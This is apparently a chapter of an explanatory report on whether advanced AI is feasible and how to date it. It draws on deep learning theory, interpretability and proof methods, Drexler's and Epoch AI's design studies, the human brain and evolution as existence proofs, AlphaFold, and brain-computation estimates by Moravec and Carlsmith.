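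The equations of training are known because people wrote them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can also record every weight at every step, which is more detail than bridge engineers ever have about their steel. Complexity still prevents prediction, because billions of weights affect one another and nobody has found a simple description of the data. Simon and colleagues call present understanding "primitive", with developers still finding most of their methods by trial and error.

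An exploratory engineer would need a law that predicts a finished network's abilities from its developer's choices. The closest candidates are scaling laws, which are fitted curves relating a network's prediction error to its size, data and computation. But these laws don't predict which abilities a network with a given error will have.

Researchers disagree about whether better laws will come. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that any theory of a neural network would depend on billions of weights, so nobody could use it to make trustworthy general predictions, however clever future engineers become. This seems too strong. A litre of air contains more than 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, and physicists predict its pressure without following any of them. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of training to work similarly, by predicting overall quantities, but they also expect it to favour accurate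 predictions of the average case over rigorous bounds on the worst case. Forecasters could use such a theory immediately, but proving that a network will perform at least to a given level requires a bound.

Each unit in a network does simple arithmetic that anyone can check, but its role in the whole is harder to identify. A common but disputed view is that many units respond to several unrelated things. For this reason, researchers often train a second, more readable network to stand in for part of the first. Its units, called features, are supposed to correspond to ideas that people can name.

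In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether these readings stay the same when a sentence is reworded. In one example, the strongest features for a sentence about growing a pathogen were about culture in the biological sense, but after a slight rewording they were about workplace culture. The researchers tested nine pairings of a language model with a stand-in network. When they replaced one word with a dictionary synonym, the average overlap was equivalent to keeping 11 to 18 of the 20 strongest features, depending on the pairing. When another AI rephrased the whole sentence, it was equivalent to keeping 5 to 14. Someone who infers a part's function from one sentence could therefore be wrong about what it does in another.

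People can sometimes prove what a network's parts do in combination. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest number from a short list. They then used each network's weights to prove a minimum accuracy for it. They tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 random starting points, and found that shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of how the network worked.

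A proof based on a network's finished weights gives a true lower bound on its performance without requiring a theory of training. But developers have those weights only after training the network, and by then nobody needs a proof that the network is possible.

The method is also hard to extend to larger problems. A network that chooses the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 has about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer could check them all. There are about 10<sup>470</sup> possible 100-word passages from a vocabulary of 50,000, so a proof has to cover them in large groups. This requires approximations, and Gross and colleagues identified the build-up of small errors as a main obstacle. If each layer could at worst double the error from the layer before, the bound after 12 layers would be 4,096 times the original error, even if the true error stayed tiny. Ladner and Althoff worked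 on one layer at a time because, they report, programs for proving such bounds do not yet scale to a whole language model.

A bridge that can hold 900 tonnes will also hold 899. Neural networks often lack this steadiness. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed the next word predicted by GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in 21% of cases. Some dictionary synonyms don't fit the sentence, so not every change was a mistake, and newer models may be steadier. But developers who add data and computation usually get a better network without calculating the least it will be able to do, whereas an engineer who adds steel to a bridge can calculate how much strength it adds.

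Training can sometimes improve the margins. When Ladner and Althoff retrained a stand-in network to make its behaviour provable, the largest error they could not rule out fell by about 90%. Even so, they could prove that a feature would survive a change of wording for only two or three of the top 20 features. They attributed this to GPT-2 itself, which reacts strongly to such changes.

Trained networks therefore meet the first condition only at the level of arithmetic and largely fail the other three. This makes no ability less likely, but it means that a paper design cannot be used to establish in advance that a trained network could have the ability, whereas engineers could use one to establish that rockets could reach orbit.

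### What physics and measurement can still establish

Some bounds are limits on the hardware, so they apply however developers produced the network, even if nobody understands it. A signal takes at least a third of a nanosecond to cross a ten-centimetre computer. At room temperature, a computer must use at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules to erase one bit.

A computer can also copy a network's weights exactly, however the network works. Suppose a company uses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train a network over 100 days, and that one copy working at human speed needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. The computers used in training perform about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second. If they ran copies as efficiently, they could run about 11,600 at once. This calculation doesn't show whether training will produce a system that can do a research engineer's job, but if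 training does, the company can have thousands of copies almost immediately.

People can also treat a trained network as a component and measure how well it performs without understanding its internals. Builders relied on the tested strength of iron long before anyone knew about atoms. If a network passes all of 1,000 randomly chosen tests, its failure rate on tasks of that kind is very probably below 0.3%.

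Engineers can then calculate what a combination of components would do. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a network gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, it will finish the whole job correctly about 37% of the time. If engineers add a checker that catches 95% of wrong steps, sends the ones it catches back for another try, and never rejects a right step, the success rate rises to about 95%. This shows that a more reliable system can be built from existing parts, even if the engineers don't understand how either part works inside.

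The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the checker's errors are independent of the network's. If the two share blind spots, the checker will miss the mistakes that matter. The tests must also resemble the real work. The bound covers only what people can assemble from today's components, so the next training run may produce a system that far exceeds it.

### Drexler's second attempt

By 2019 trained networks could recognise images, transcribe speech and translate, so Drexler no longer had to begin with an imaginary copy of a brain. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he used these networks to compare computers with the brain.

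His reference machine could perform 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and cost about $150,000 in 2017. For each task, he calculated what share of this machine's capacity a network needed to work at human speed. He then guessed what share of a brain's activity an equivalent task would use, and divided the brain's share by the machine's.

| Task | Share of the machine | Guessed share of the brain | Machine capacity ÷ brain capacity |
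|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising images | 1/100,000 | 1/1,000 | 100 |
| Transcribing speech | 1/1,000,000 | 1/1,000 | 1,000 |
| Translating text | 1/10,000 | 1/100 | 100 |

An older retina-based comparison by the roboticist Hans Moravec gave a ratio of about 10. Drexler concluded that the machine probably equalled or exceeded the brain in raw capacity. With suitable software, affordable computers could then do human-level work at superhuman speed.

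Drexler took the machine's share from published figures but acknowledged that the brain's share is a judgement. For images, he supposed that the visual cortex makes up at least a tenth of the brain and that the network's task would take about 1% of it. If the true figure were 0.01%, the machine would only equal the brain. Other methods give much lower ratios. Drexler read 2008 estimates of the computation needed to emulate a brain as implying ratios between 1 and one in ten million, depending on how much detail the emulation includes.

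The comparison also has a selection effect, because Drexler could use only tasks that networks already did well, and these may be the tasks that suit computers best. In 2019 there was no network to measure on a task such as running a research project. Drexler assumed "suitable software" in this argument and a copied brain in 1986, and in both cases he took the ability for granted and then calculated its speed.

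The larger change in Drexler's thinking was in how he expected people to get the software. He had explained it in a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*. When nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, researchers had started from human beings and abstracted until they had a perfectly rational agent. By 2018 they could see that AI systems came from research and development and performed tasks.

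Drexler argued that if AI will gradually automate human tasks, and AI research consists of human tasks, then AI will gradually automate AI research. Progress could speed up without any single system rewriting itself. He expected the result to be a wide range of AI services, including the service of developing new ones. A translation system, for example, might use extensive knowledge of chemistry and history but still only translate text. The first premise is an assumption about the future, so the conclusion is no more certain than that assumption.

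OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after the report came out. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler compared his expectations with what had happened. He thought his general picture had held up well and that language models strengthened the hardware comparison by extending it to more obviously intellectual tasks. But he wrote that the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that one general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, and he conceded that language models undercut that argument significantly but not decisively.

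His experience is useful evidence about the approach. He looked closely at how developers worked in 2018 and correctly expected them to automate more and more of their own research, as OpenAI later did with its "research intern". But studying their work did not lead him to predict the general-purpose language models that training was about to produce.

### Assume the AI, then study the technology

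Design studies work better on solar panels and spacecraft than on trained networks. The research group Epoch AI takes advantage of this in a proposal in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026). People often claim that within a year or two of automating AI research, AI systems will invent technologies such as molecular factories or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Epoch AI considers very rapid improvement in AI quite plausible, but argues that researchers have thought hard about how good AI might become and hardly at all about how difficult these technologies are.

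It proposes that researchers first pick a technology and define it concretely, for example a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself and launches them onward. They would then state their assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what robots they can control. Finally, they would estimate the time or resources these workers would need to develop the technology.

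Epoch AI knows of only one public design study applied to AI. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour, and found that the system could double on a timescale of weeks. In a related study, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined a probe design from the 1980s with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. Their study included no explicit assumptions about AI, which Epoch AI wants to add.

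One objection is that people already do this kind of work. Epoch AI replies that most of them study economic growth, and a forecast of world output does not show when anyone could build a particular weapon or spacecraft. Others point to fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days. This proves that physical things can multiply that fast, but is weak evidence about how fast factories could.

A second objection is that the future is too uncertain. Epoch AI responds by citing Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets and Arthur C. Clarke, who described communication satellites about 19 years before they worked reliably. It admits that it selected these successes, but argues that the task is easier than forecasting because researchers only have to find a plausible route to the technology, not say when it will exist.

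That reply fits the first two steps better than the third, which estimates how long the work would take. The estimate has no calendar date and depends on the assumptions about AI, so it is not a forecast, but it still requires a rate of progress. Drexler's studies of molecular machines didn't include one.

Epoch AI uses a lower bound to answer the last objection, that nobody can model a mind far more capable than a human one. Suppose researchers show that a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts at almost all intellectual work, could develop molecular factories within a few years. The same number of more capable AIs could then do it too. If researchers instead find that the expert-level AIs would probably fail, smarter ones might still succeed, but people would at least know which extra ability they were arguing about.

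A simple case shows why the assumptions need varying. Suppose human researchers would take 20 years to develop a technology, spending 15 years thinking and 5 waiting for experiments. AIs that think a hundred times faster would do the thinking in about eight weeks, so the project would take a little over five years. AIs that think a million times faster, as Drexler's copied brain would, would save only about eight more weeks. To shorten the project further, the AIs would have to manage with fewer experiments or run more of them at once, and nobody knows how many experiments a molecular factory would require.

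## The human brain as an existence proof

People who want to show that general intelligence is possible usually point to the brain, because that argument doesn't require knowing how to design or train such a system, which nobody can yet design on paper. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calls the brain "the only existence proof that we know of so far" for general intelligence (Hassabis and Manyika, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, 2026). By general intelligence he means all the cognitive abilities of the human mind.

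### The argument in numbered premises

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. It shows general intelligence, and it runs on about 20 watts.
3. What one physical system does, another can do.
4. So people can build a system with general intelligence.

Estimates of the brain's power use vary, and Drexler used 15 watts. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. That includes the energy for learning and thinking, but not the energy used by the body that keeps it alive. General intelligence is therefore physically possible with that much energy, and perhaps with much less.

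Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that the ceiling is at least at human level, since anything that exists is possible. Premise 3 adds that people could build something else that reaches it. That conclusion still does not require a computer, because a brain that biologists grew in a tank would satisfy it. Applying the argument to AI requires the further assumption that digital computers can do what brains do, and applying it to today's AI companies also requires assuming that training can find the right program at an affordable cost.

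Many people also claim that the ceiling on intelligence lies far above human level. Other evidence gives this some support. Evolution did not select for intelligence as such, and *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that improvements in intelligence often use more energy or delay maturity, which can outweigh the benefits. Natural selection may therefore have stopped well short of what physics allows. The strength of chess programs and the speed of electronic signals also support the claim. But the existence of brains by itself shows only that the ceiling is at least at human level, and it could be just above that level.

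### Are brains physical, and are they general?

The best-known mathematical challenge to the first premise comes from the logician Kurt Gödel. He proved that any consistent set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove some true statements about numbers. A computer program follows a fixed set of rules, so if mathematicians could always see truths that such a set cannot prove, their minds could not be computer programs.

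*Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) quotes Gödel's own, more careful conclusion that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or some problems about whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable. An argument against machine intelligence depends on the first alternative, which Gödel did not prove. Nobody has shown that people could solve every mathematical problem, even given unlimited time. A machine could also match the best mathematicians in history while leaving many problems unsolved, as they did.

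There is good evidence that human abilities depend on the physical brain. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man stayed articulate and could still solve small puzzles, but he made terrible financial decisions and took hours to choose his socks. People who think that consciousness is not physical can still accept the first premise in the form the argument needs, which concerns only what brains can do.

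One objection to the second premise is that human intelligence isn't really general. Sutskever told Patel that a human is not an AGI (artificial general intelligence), because each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and has to keep learning. Hassabis agrees that every finite system must specialise to some degree, but he thinks the brain can learn almost anything, and he notes that minds evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent science. So the premise is safest if "general" describes what a brain can learn rather than what it already knows.

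The working example in this argument is a brain with a body, a language, teachers and libraries. A child who grew up without other people would not invent the telescope. The 20 watts cover only the brain, so including the rest weakens the power figure. It weakens the argument's conclusion less, because machines can also use libraries and teachers.

### From physical to computable

Premise 3 is false as stated, because a computer can simulate a storm without making anything wet. The premise is more plausible for processes that consist of handling information. Rapaport (2023) argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that an imitation of such a process can be a real instance of it. For example, a simulated pocket calculator really does add.

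In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) are strict materialists, but they deny that the brain's existence shows that computers could match it. They argue that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so no amount of computing power will reproduce the behaviour of a system that nobody can model adequately. They classify the brain as a complex system, meaning among other things that its parts depend on one another, its behaviour depends on context, and it never settles into equilibrium. Mathematics can model such systems only partially, they argue, so AGI is impossible.

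The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average along one long history equals the average across all possible histories. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble in which a coin toss multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two numbers is 1.05, so the players' average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what they started with, a loss of about 5% a round. If many people start with £100 and play 100 rounds, the mean result is about £13,150 but the typical player has about 52 pence, so the group's average is a poor guide to what will happen to one person.

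Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. The usual guarantee that a trained system will keep working assumes that later data come from the same distribution as the training data, meaning that the same kinds of cases turn up as often as they did in training. They argue that this assumption always fails because human life keeps producing new situations, and that good test results therefore guarantee nothing about future performance.

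Landgrebe and Smith are right that learning theory does not guarantee that a system will cope with a changing world. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) similarly complains that the standard theory of learning describes a student preparing for an exam with last year's problems, and not an Einstein predicting something unlike anything yet observed. But Landgrebe and Smith also write that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. At least one physical system therefore copes with a changing world without a guarantee, so if a computer cannot, the missing guarantee is not the reason.

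Opponents of Landgrebe and Smith often appeal to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which says that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a quantum computer so that the principle would cover quantum systems. If the principle is true, some computer could simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that it is an unproved conjecture. They add that a simulation would need the equations for roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and their starting state, which nobody can measure. Even an exact simulation, they argue, would reproduce only one history of one brain and would not predict an open environment.

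The difficulty of measuring a brain is a strong objection to copying one particle by particle. But it limits what people can achieve rather than what physical law permits, and Landgrebe and Smith grant that simulation in principle is compatible with their view. Their objection about a single history is weaker, because every person also lives through a single history and nobody's brain predicts its whole environment. If a simulated brain took in new information and responded as the original would have, it would be as intelligent as the original.

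Rapaport's critique is of an earlier book by Landgrebe and Smith, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. He distinguishes the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems from the stronger claim that no such method can exist. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger claim but support only the weaker one. Mathematicians do sometimes prove that a method cannot exist, as Alan Turing did when he showed that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith cite this result as an example of mathematical impossibility but offer no such proof for AGI. They cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out a future revolution in mathematics.

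He also disputes their assumption that engineers can reach human-level intelligence only by emulating the brain. A machine that emulates an ability goes through the same steps as the original, while one that simulates it only has to produce the same results. Two programs can sort a list correctly by different methods, for example. Human abilities also vary, so a machine only has to fall within the human range. The book's standard for self-driving cars is the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, but Rapaport would be satisfied if the cars had fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

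Training makes this objection stronger, because developers no longer have to write down a model of language before building a system that uses it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a trained network is itself a huge implicit model, and that no collection of data can adequately sample human behaviour. The dispute is then about how much a network can learn from an inadequate sample, which researchers can investigate by experiment.

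### Testing the claim about new sequences

Landgrebe and Smith make a prediction that such experiments can check. If testers keep renewing their data and hold it out of training, they expect machines to fail on sequences of tokens that did not appear in the training data. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.)

Taken literally, this claim was already false when they published it in October 2026. Nearly every long question people type into chatbots is a new sequence, and chatbots answer many of them well. OpenAI's "research intern", which completes research tasks under human direction, is stronger evidence against it, because a system that does research has to read and respond to the results of new experiments, which cannot have been in its training data.

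A weaker version of the prediction is still open. Machines might cope with new combinations of familiar things but fail when something is different in kind from anything they have encountered. Hassabis proposes testing this by training a system only on what people knew by 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Early in 2026 he thought the answer was clearly no. OpenAI's results don't settle the question, since people still choose the research intern's priorities and often have to intervene.

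Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case when they criticise benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. They describe an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, that a strong model had not consistently solved. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and some models could reproduce reference solutions from memory. On a successor test that used unpublished code, leading models scored about 23% at its release, compared with over 70% for similar models on the old one. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that some of that gap comes from harder tasks, and that a faulty test doesn't show that an ability is missing. They also note that language models are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to handle new material.

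### How much data people need

Some people use the brain to support a narrower conclusion about learning. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are worse at applying what they have learned to new cases. He compared a competitive programming student who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models are an even more extreme version of the first.

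Language models can train on far more words than a child hears. If a child hears 15,000 words a day, the total by age 15 is roughly 82 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training on billions or trillions of examples, and a training set of ten trillion words would contain as many words as about 120,000 such children hear by that age. Even if children hear three times as many words as assumed here, the training set would still be equivalent to about 40,000 children.

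The comparison is not quite fair to the model. Children also see, touch and move, so words are a small part of what they learn from. A trained model also knows far more than any 15-year-old. Sutskever argues that the teenager knows much less but understands what they know more deeply, and doesn't make some of the mistakes models do.

Sutskever concludes that better learning is possible, because people do it. This existence proof is sound, because some physical system reaches a human depth of understanding from a human amount of experience, so the best possible learning method needs no more experience than that. But it doesn't show what that method is. Sutskever has opinions about the method, but he would not discuss them in public. He also said that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which could be an obstacle. In that case, a machine might need much more computation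 to learn from as little data as people do.

The better people learn compared with current models, the more room there is for a new method to improve those models. But a large difference also suggests that current training works differently from the brain, which makes the brain weaker evidence about where current training will lead.

### Does evolution count as training?

Hundreds of millions of years of natural selection shaped the newborn brain, so someone could argue that evolution was the real pre-training and childhood a short final stage. A fair comparison would then have to include the experience of all our ancestors.

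Sutskever accepts that evolution has probably given people a great deal of help with seeing and moving, because animals have needed to do both for a very long time. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but they start with excellent vision. He thinks mathematics and programming are different, because they hardly existed until recently and natural selection had no time to prepare people for them. He infers that if people still learn them quickly and reliably, they have a better general method of learning and not just useful inherited knowledge.

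One reply is that new skills can be built out of old ones. A mathematician uses memory, language and a sense of space, all of which are much older than algebra. So although mathematics is too recent for evolution to have supplied mathematical knowledge, evolution may still have supplied more than a general learning method.

The size of the human genome limits what people can inherit genetically. The genome has about three billion letters, each carrying up to two bits, or around 750 megabytes in total. That is far too little to set the strength of each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. The genome must encode something more compact, such as a layout, some drives and rules for learning. In machine learning terms, this is closer to a developer's choice of architecture and objective than to a set of trained weights.

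Whether to count evolution therefore depends on the question. We can leave it out when asking whether a compact starting design can learn from one lifetime of experience, since every child does this, but not when asking how hard such a design is to find, because the design children start with came from evolution.

### Why every civilisation finds that it evolved

Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both used evolution as evidence about what engineers can do. In Chalmers's version, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight or miracles, so people can probably produce human-level AI before long. The argument treats evolution as an upper bound on the difficulty of finding intelligence, since a blind process found it on one planet in a few billion years.

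Shulman and Bostrom found a flaw in this reasoning. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, all evolved observers will find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet. Because of this observation selection effect, our own existence may be only weak evidence of how likely intelligence is to evolve.

How little this tells us depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom explain with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone who knows all this learns that their room is one of the first ten, and wonders how the coin landed.

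Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who exists in the relevant group. Before seeing the room number, heads and tails are equally likely. A low number is certain after heads but has only a 1% chance after tails, so the probability of heads rises to

1 ÷ (1 + 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99%

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should also treat their own existence as evidence that many people exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads at the start. The low room number then favours heads by the same factor, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

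Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, if the relevant group is all evolved intelligent beings, the fact that we evolved is no evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily, because every member of the group would observe the same thing either way. The Self-Indication Assumption favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10<sup>1000</sup>, because easy evolution would produce that many times more observers like us. This would rescue Chalmers's argument, but Shulman and Bostrom recognise that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence.

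They therefore looked for evidence that the selection effect does not bias. Any planet with observers must have produced the steps that led to them, but it need not have produced the same abilities more than once. On Earth, these abilities did evolve again. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also evolved their intelligence separately.

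This makes some of the steps look fairly easy. But nervous systems evolved only once, in a common ancestor of all those animals, so that step might have needed enormous luck. The step from a crow's abilities to a person's might have needed it too. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that, without the Self-Indication Assumption, the record is still consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, but rules out many particular ways it could be hard. The record should therefore make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

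Even if the human brain arose by a one-in-10<sup>1000</sup> accident, it still proves that intelligence is possible. But such an accident would weaken the upper bound that evolution places on the difficulty of producing intelligence, because the search would include the failures on all the other planets, and nobody could repeat a search of that size.

### Hassabis's conjecture and protein folding

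In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) conjectured that any pattern found in nature "can be efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm", meaning one that runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one. Human thought is a pattern found in nature, so the conjecture implies that some learning algorithm could model it efficiently. This is a much bolder claim than the brain argument, but if true, it would supply that argument's missing premise about training.

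His reason is that natural things, such as cells, mountains and the orbits of planets, have survived some process of selection or wear. He expects whatever survives to have a stable structure, which a network can learn. The network does an enormous amount of computation once, during training, and can then use what it learned to search only the plausible answers.

His main example is protein folding. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and in a cell it folds into a particular shape that largely determines what it does. In the 1960s the biologist Cyrus Levinthal noticed that a chain could not find this shape by trying every possible one. *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times* (Ivankov and Finkelstein, 2020) gives a cautious version of the calculation. If each of 100 amino acids can take only two positions, the chain has 2<sup>100</sup>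 possible shapes. At a trillion shapes a second, trying them all would take about 40 billion years. Real proteins fold within minutes, many in a fraction of a second.

Mathematicians have proved that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape by sampling is "NP-hard". In practice, this means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the chain gets longer, and most researchers think no such method exists. If proteins always folded into their lowest-energy shape, nature would be doing something that computers apparently cannot. Aaronson (2005), in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, surveyed proposals for solving such hard problems with physical systems, including soap bubbles and proteins, and did not believe that any of them would work.

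Proteins can fold despite a hardness proof because the proof concerns the worst cases, and proteins don't have to solve every case. *Computational complexity of the landscape I* points out that random chains of amino acids generally fail to settle into a single shape. Evolution favoured chains that fold well, because organisms with badly folded proteins are less likely to survive. As with Shulman and Bostrom's planets, we mostly observe the successes. Ivankov and Finkelstein also explain how these chains avoid a blind search. Part of the chain folds first while the rest stays loose, so the chain gains some stability before it loses all its freedom to move. They calculate that this makes folding fast enough for chains of up to about 500 amino acids.

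AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, uses the results of the same selection. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) trained a network on structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. For each new protein, the network also receives the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. Positions in the chain that tend to change together as proteins evolve are often close together in the folded shape, so these sequences contain evidence about the shape.

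A blind test in 2020 used protein structures that laboratories had recently solved but not made public. AlphaFold's typical error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. AlphaFold also did well when no similar structure was known. This result is good evidence for a version of the conjecture, because a learning algorithm found a shortcut where detailed physical simulation had been too slow for even moderately large proteins. It also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, because these proteins were absent from the training data.

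AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but not how the protein folds into it, and it may not have learned the underlying physics. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tested AlphaFold 3, a later version, on 200 proteins, replacing more and more of their amino acids with ones chosen to disrupt the structure. Even with 40% replaced, the predicted overall fold of single-chain proteins stayed the same on average. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the program relies heavily on memorised structures. They compared its predictions with one another, not with laboratory measurements of the altered proteins, so their results show that it is insensitive to these changes but not exactly how often it is wrong.

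Proteins that switch between two shapes provide a more direct test. According to *Evolving concepts of the protein universe*, the 2020 version of AlphaFold, on its default settings, missed 85 of 93 alternative shapes. When researchers searched the sequences of related proteins with another method, they found traces of both shapes in every case they could analyse, so the sequences contained a pattern that AlphaFold had not learned. This is compatible with the conjecture, which requires only that some learning algorithm would succeed. But it also shows how hard the conjecture is to refute, since any failure can be blamed on the algorithm.

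The word "nature" is also ambiguous. Computers are physical objects, and they produce encrypted messages that are secure only if nobody has an efficient way to find the pattern. If those messages count as patterns found in nature, the conjecture implies that ordinary learning algorithms can break the codes. If only things that evolved or endured count, the conjecture is more believable, but then someone has to decide whether a given human ability counts.

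Hassabis is more cautious about which problems today's methods can solve. He looks for problems with a huge space of possible answers, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Predicting protein structures met all these conditions, with about 150,000 known structures to learn from. General intelligence meets them less well, because networks have a vast amount of text to learn from, but nobody has a score for good judgement as clear as a win at Go. Hassabis calls it an open empirical question whether larger versions of current models will be enough for AGI, and he would not be surprised if it needed a few more breakthroughs as important as the transformer.

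## Brains and evolution as measures for dating advanced AI

The brain proves that general intelligence is possible, but it doesn't show when machines will have it. To work out a date, forecasters have estimated how much computation nature used, assumed that a machine would need about as much, or at most as much, and then calculated when people would be able to afford it. The assumption about how much a machine would need is a linking premise, and it depends on whether forecasters count what one brain computes in a second, what it computes in a lifetime, or what all the animals that ever lived have computed.

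### Moravec's retina

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated that the brain does about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky treats 2010 as Moravec's date for human-level AI, but other readers of the book say Moravec expected personal computers to reach the same speed only around 2028. His supercomputer forecast was about right, but nobody in 2008 had a program that could make such a machine think.

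Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave a fuller calculation. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

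1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec checked this figure against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

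The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the estimate, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec doubted that anyone would use one to imitate a single person. He therefore asked when hardware that matched the estimate would cost $1,000, and his answer was the 2020s. If $1,000 bought a billion instructions per second at the time, the price would have to fall by a factor of 100,000, or about 17 halvings. That would take 33 years at the pace of the early post-war decades, 25 years at the pace of the 1980s, and 17 years at the pace of the late 1990s.

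Moravec's premise, stated in *Power and Presence* (1998), was that the growth of computing power sets the pace for the arrival of intelligent machines. Programs that read printed text gave him some evidence. They relied on hand-written rules when computers were slow, and programs that learned new typefaces from examples appeared once computers were about ten times faster. He also expected companies to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than the ones inside the robots. But he based his predicted date on the computation needed to run a mind, and finding the right program can take far more computation.

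### How much computation is enough to run a brain's abilities?

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating the brain's computation. The method he relied on most counts signals between neurons. The brain has between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 2 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate the effect of each signal, the total is roughly 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second.

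Another method uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit on its computation. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain's 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. If each FLOP in an equivalent calculation would erase at least one bit, the brain cannot be doing more than about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second. Carlsmith found some arguments of this kind persuasive but did not consider the method conclusive.

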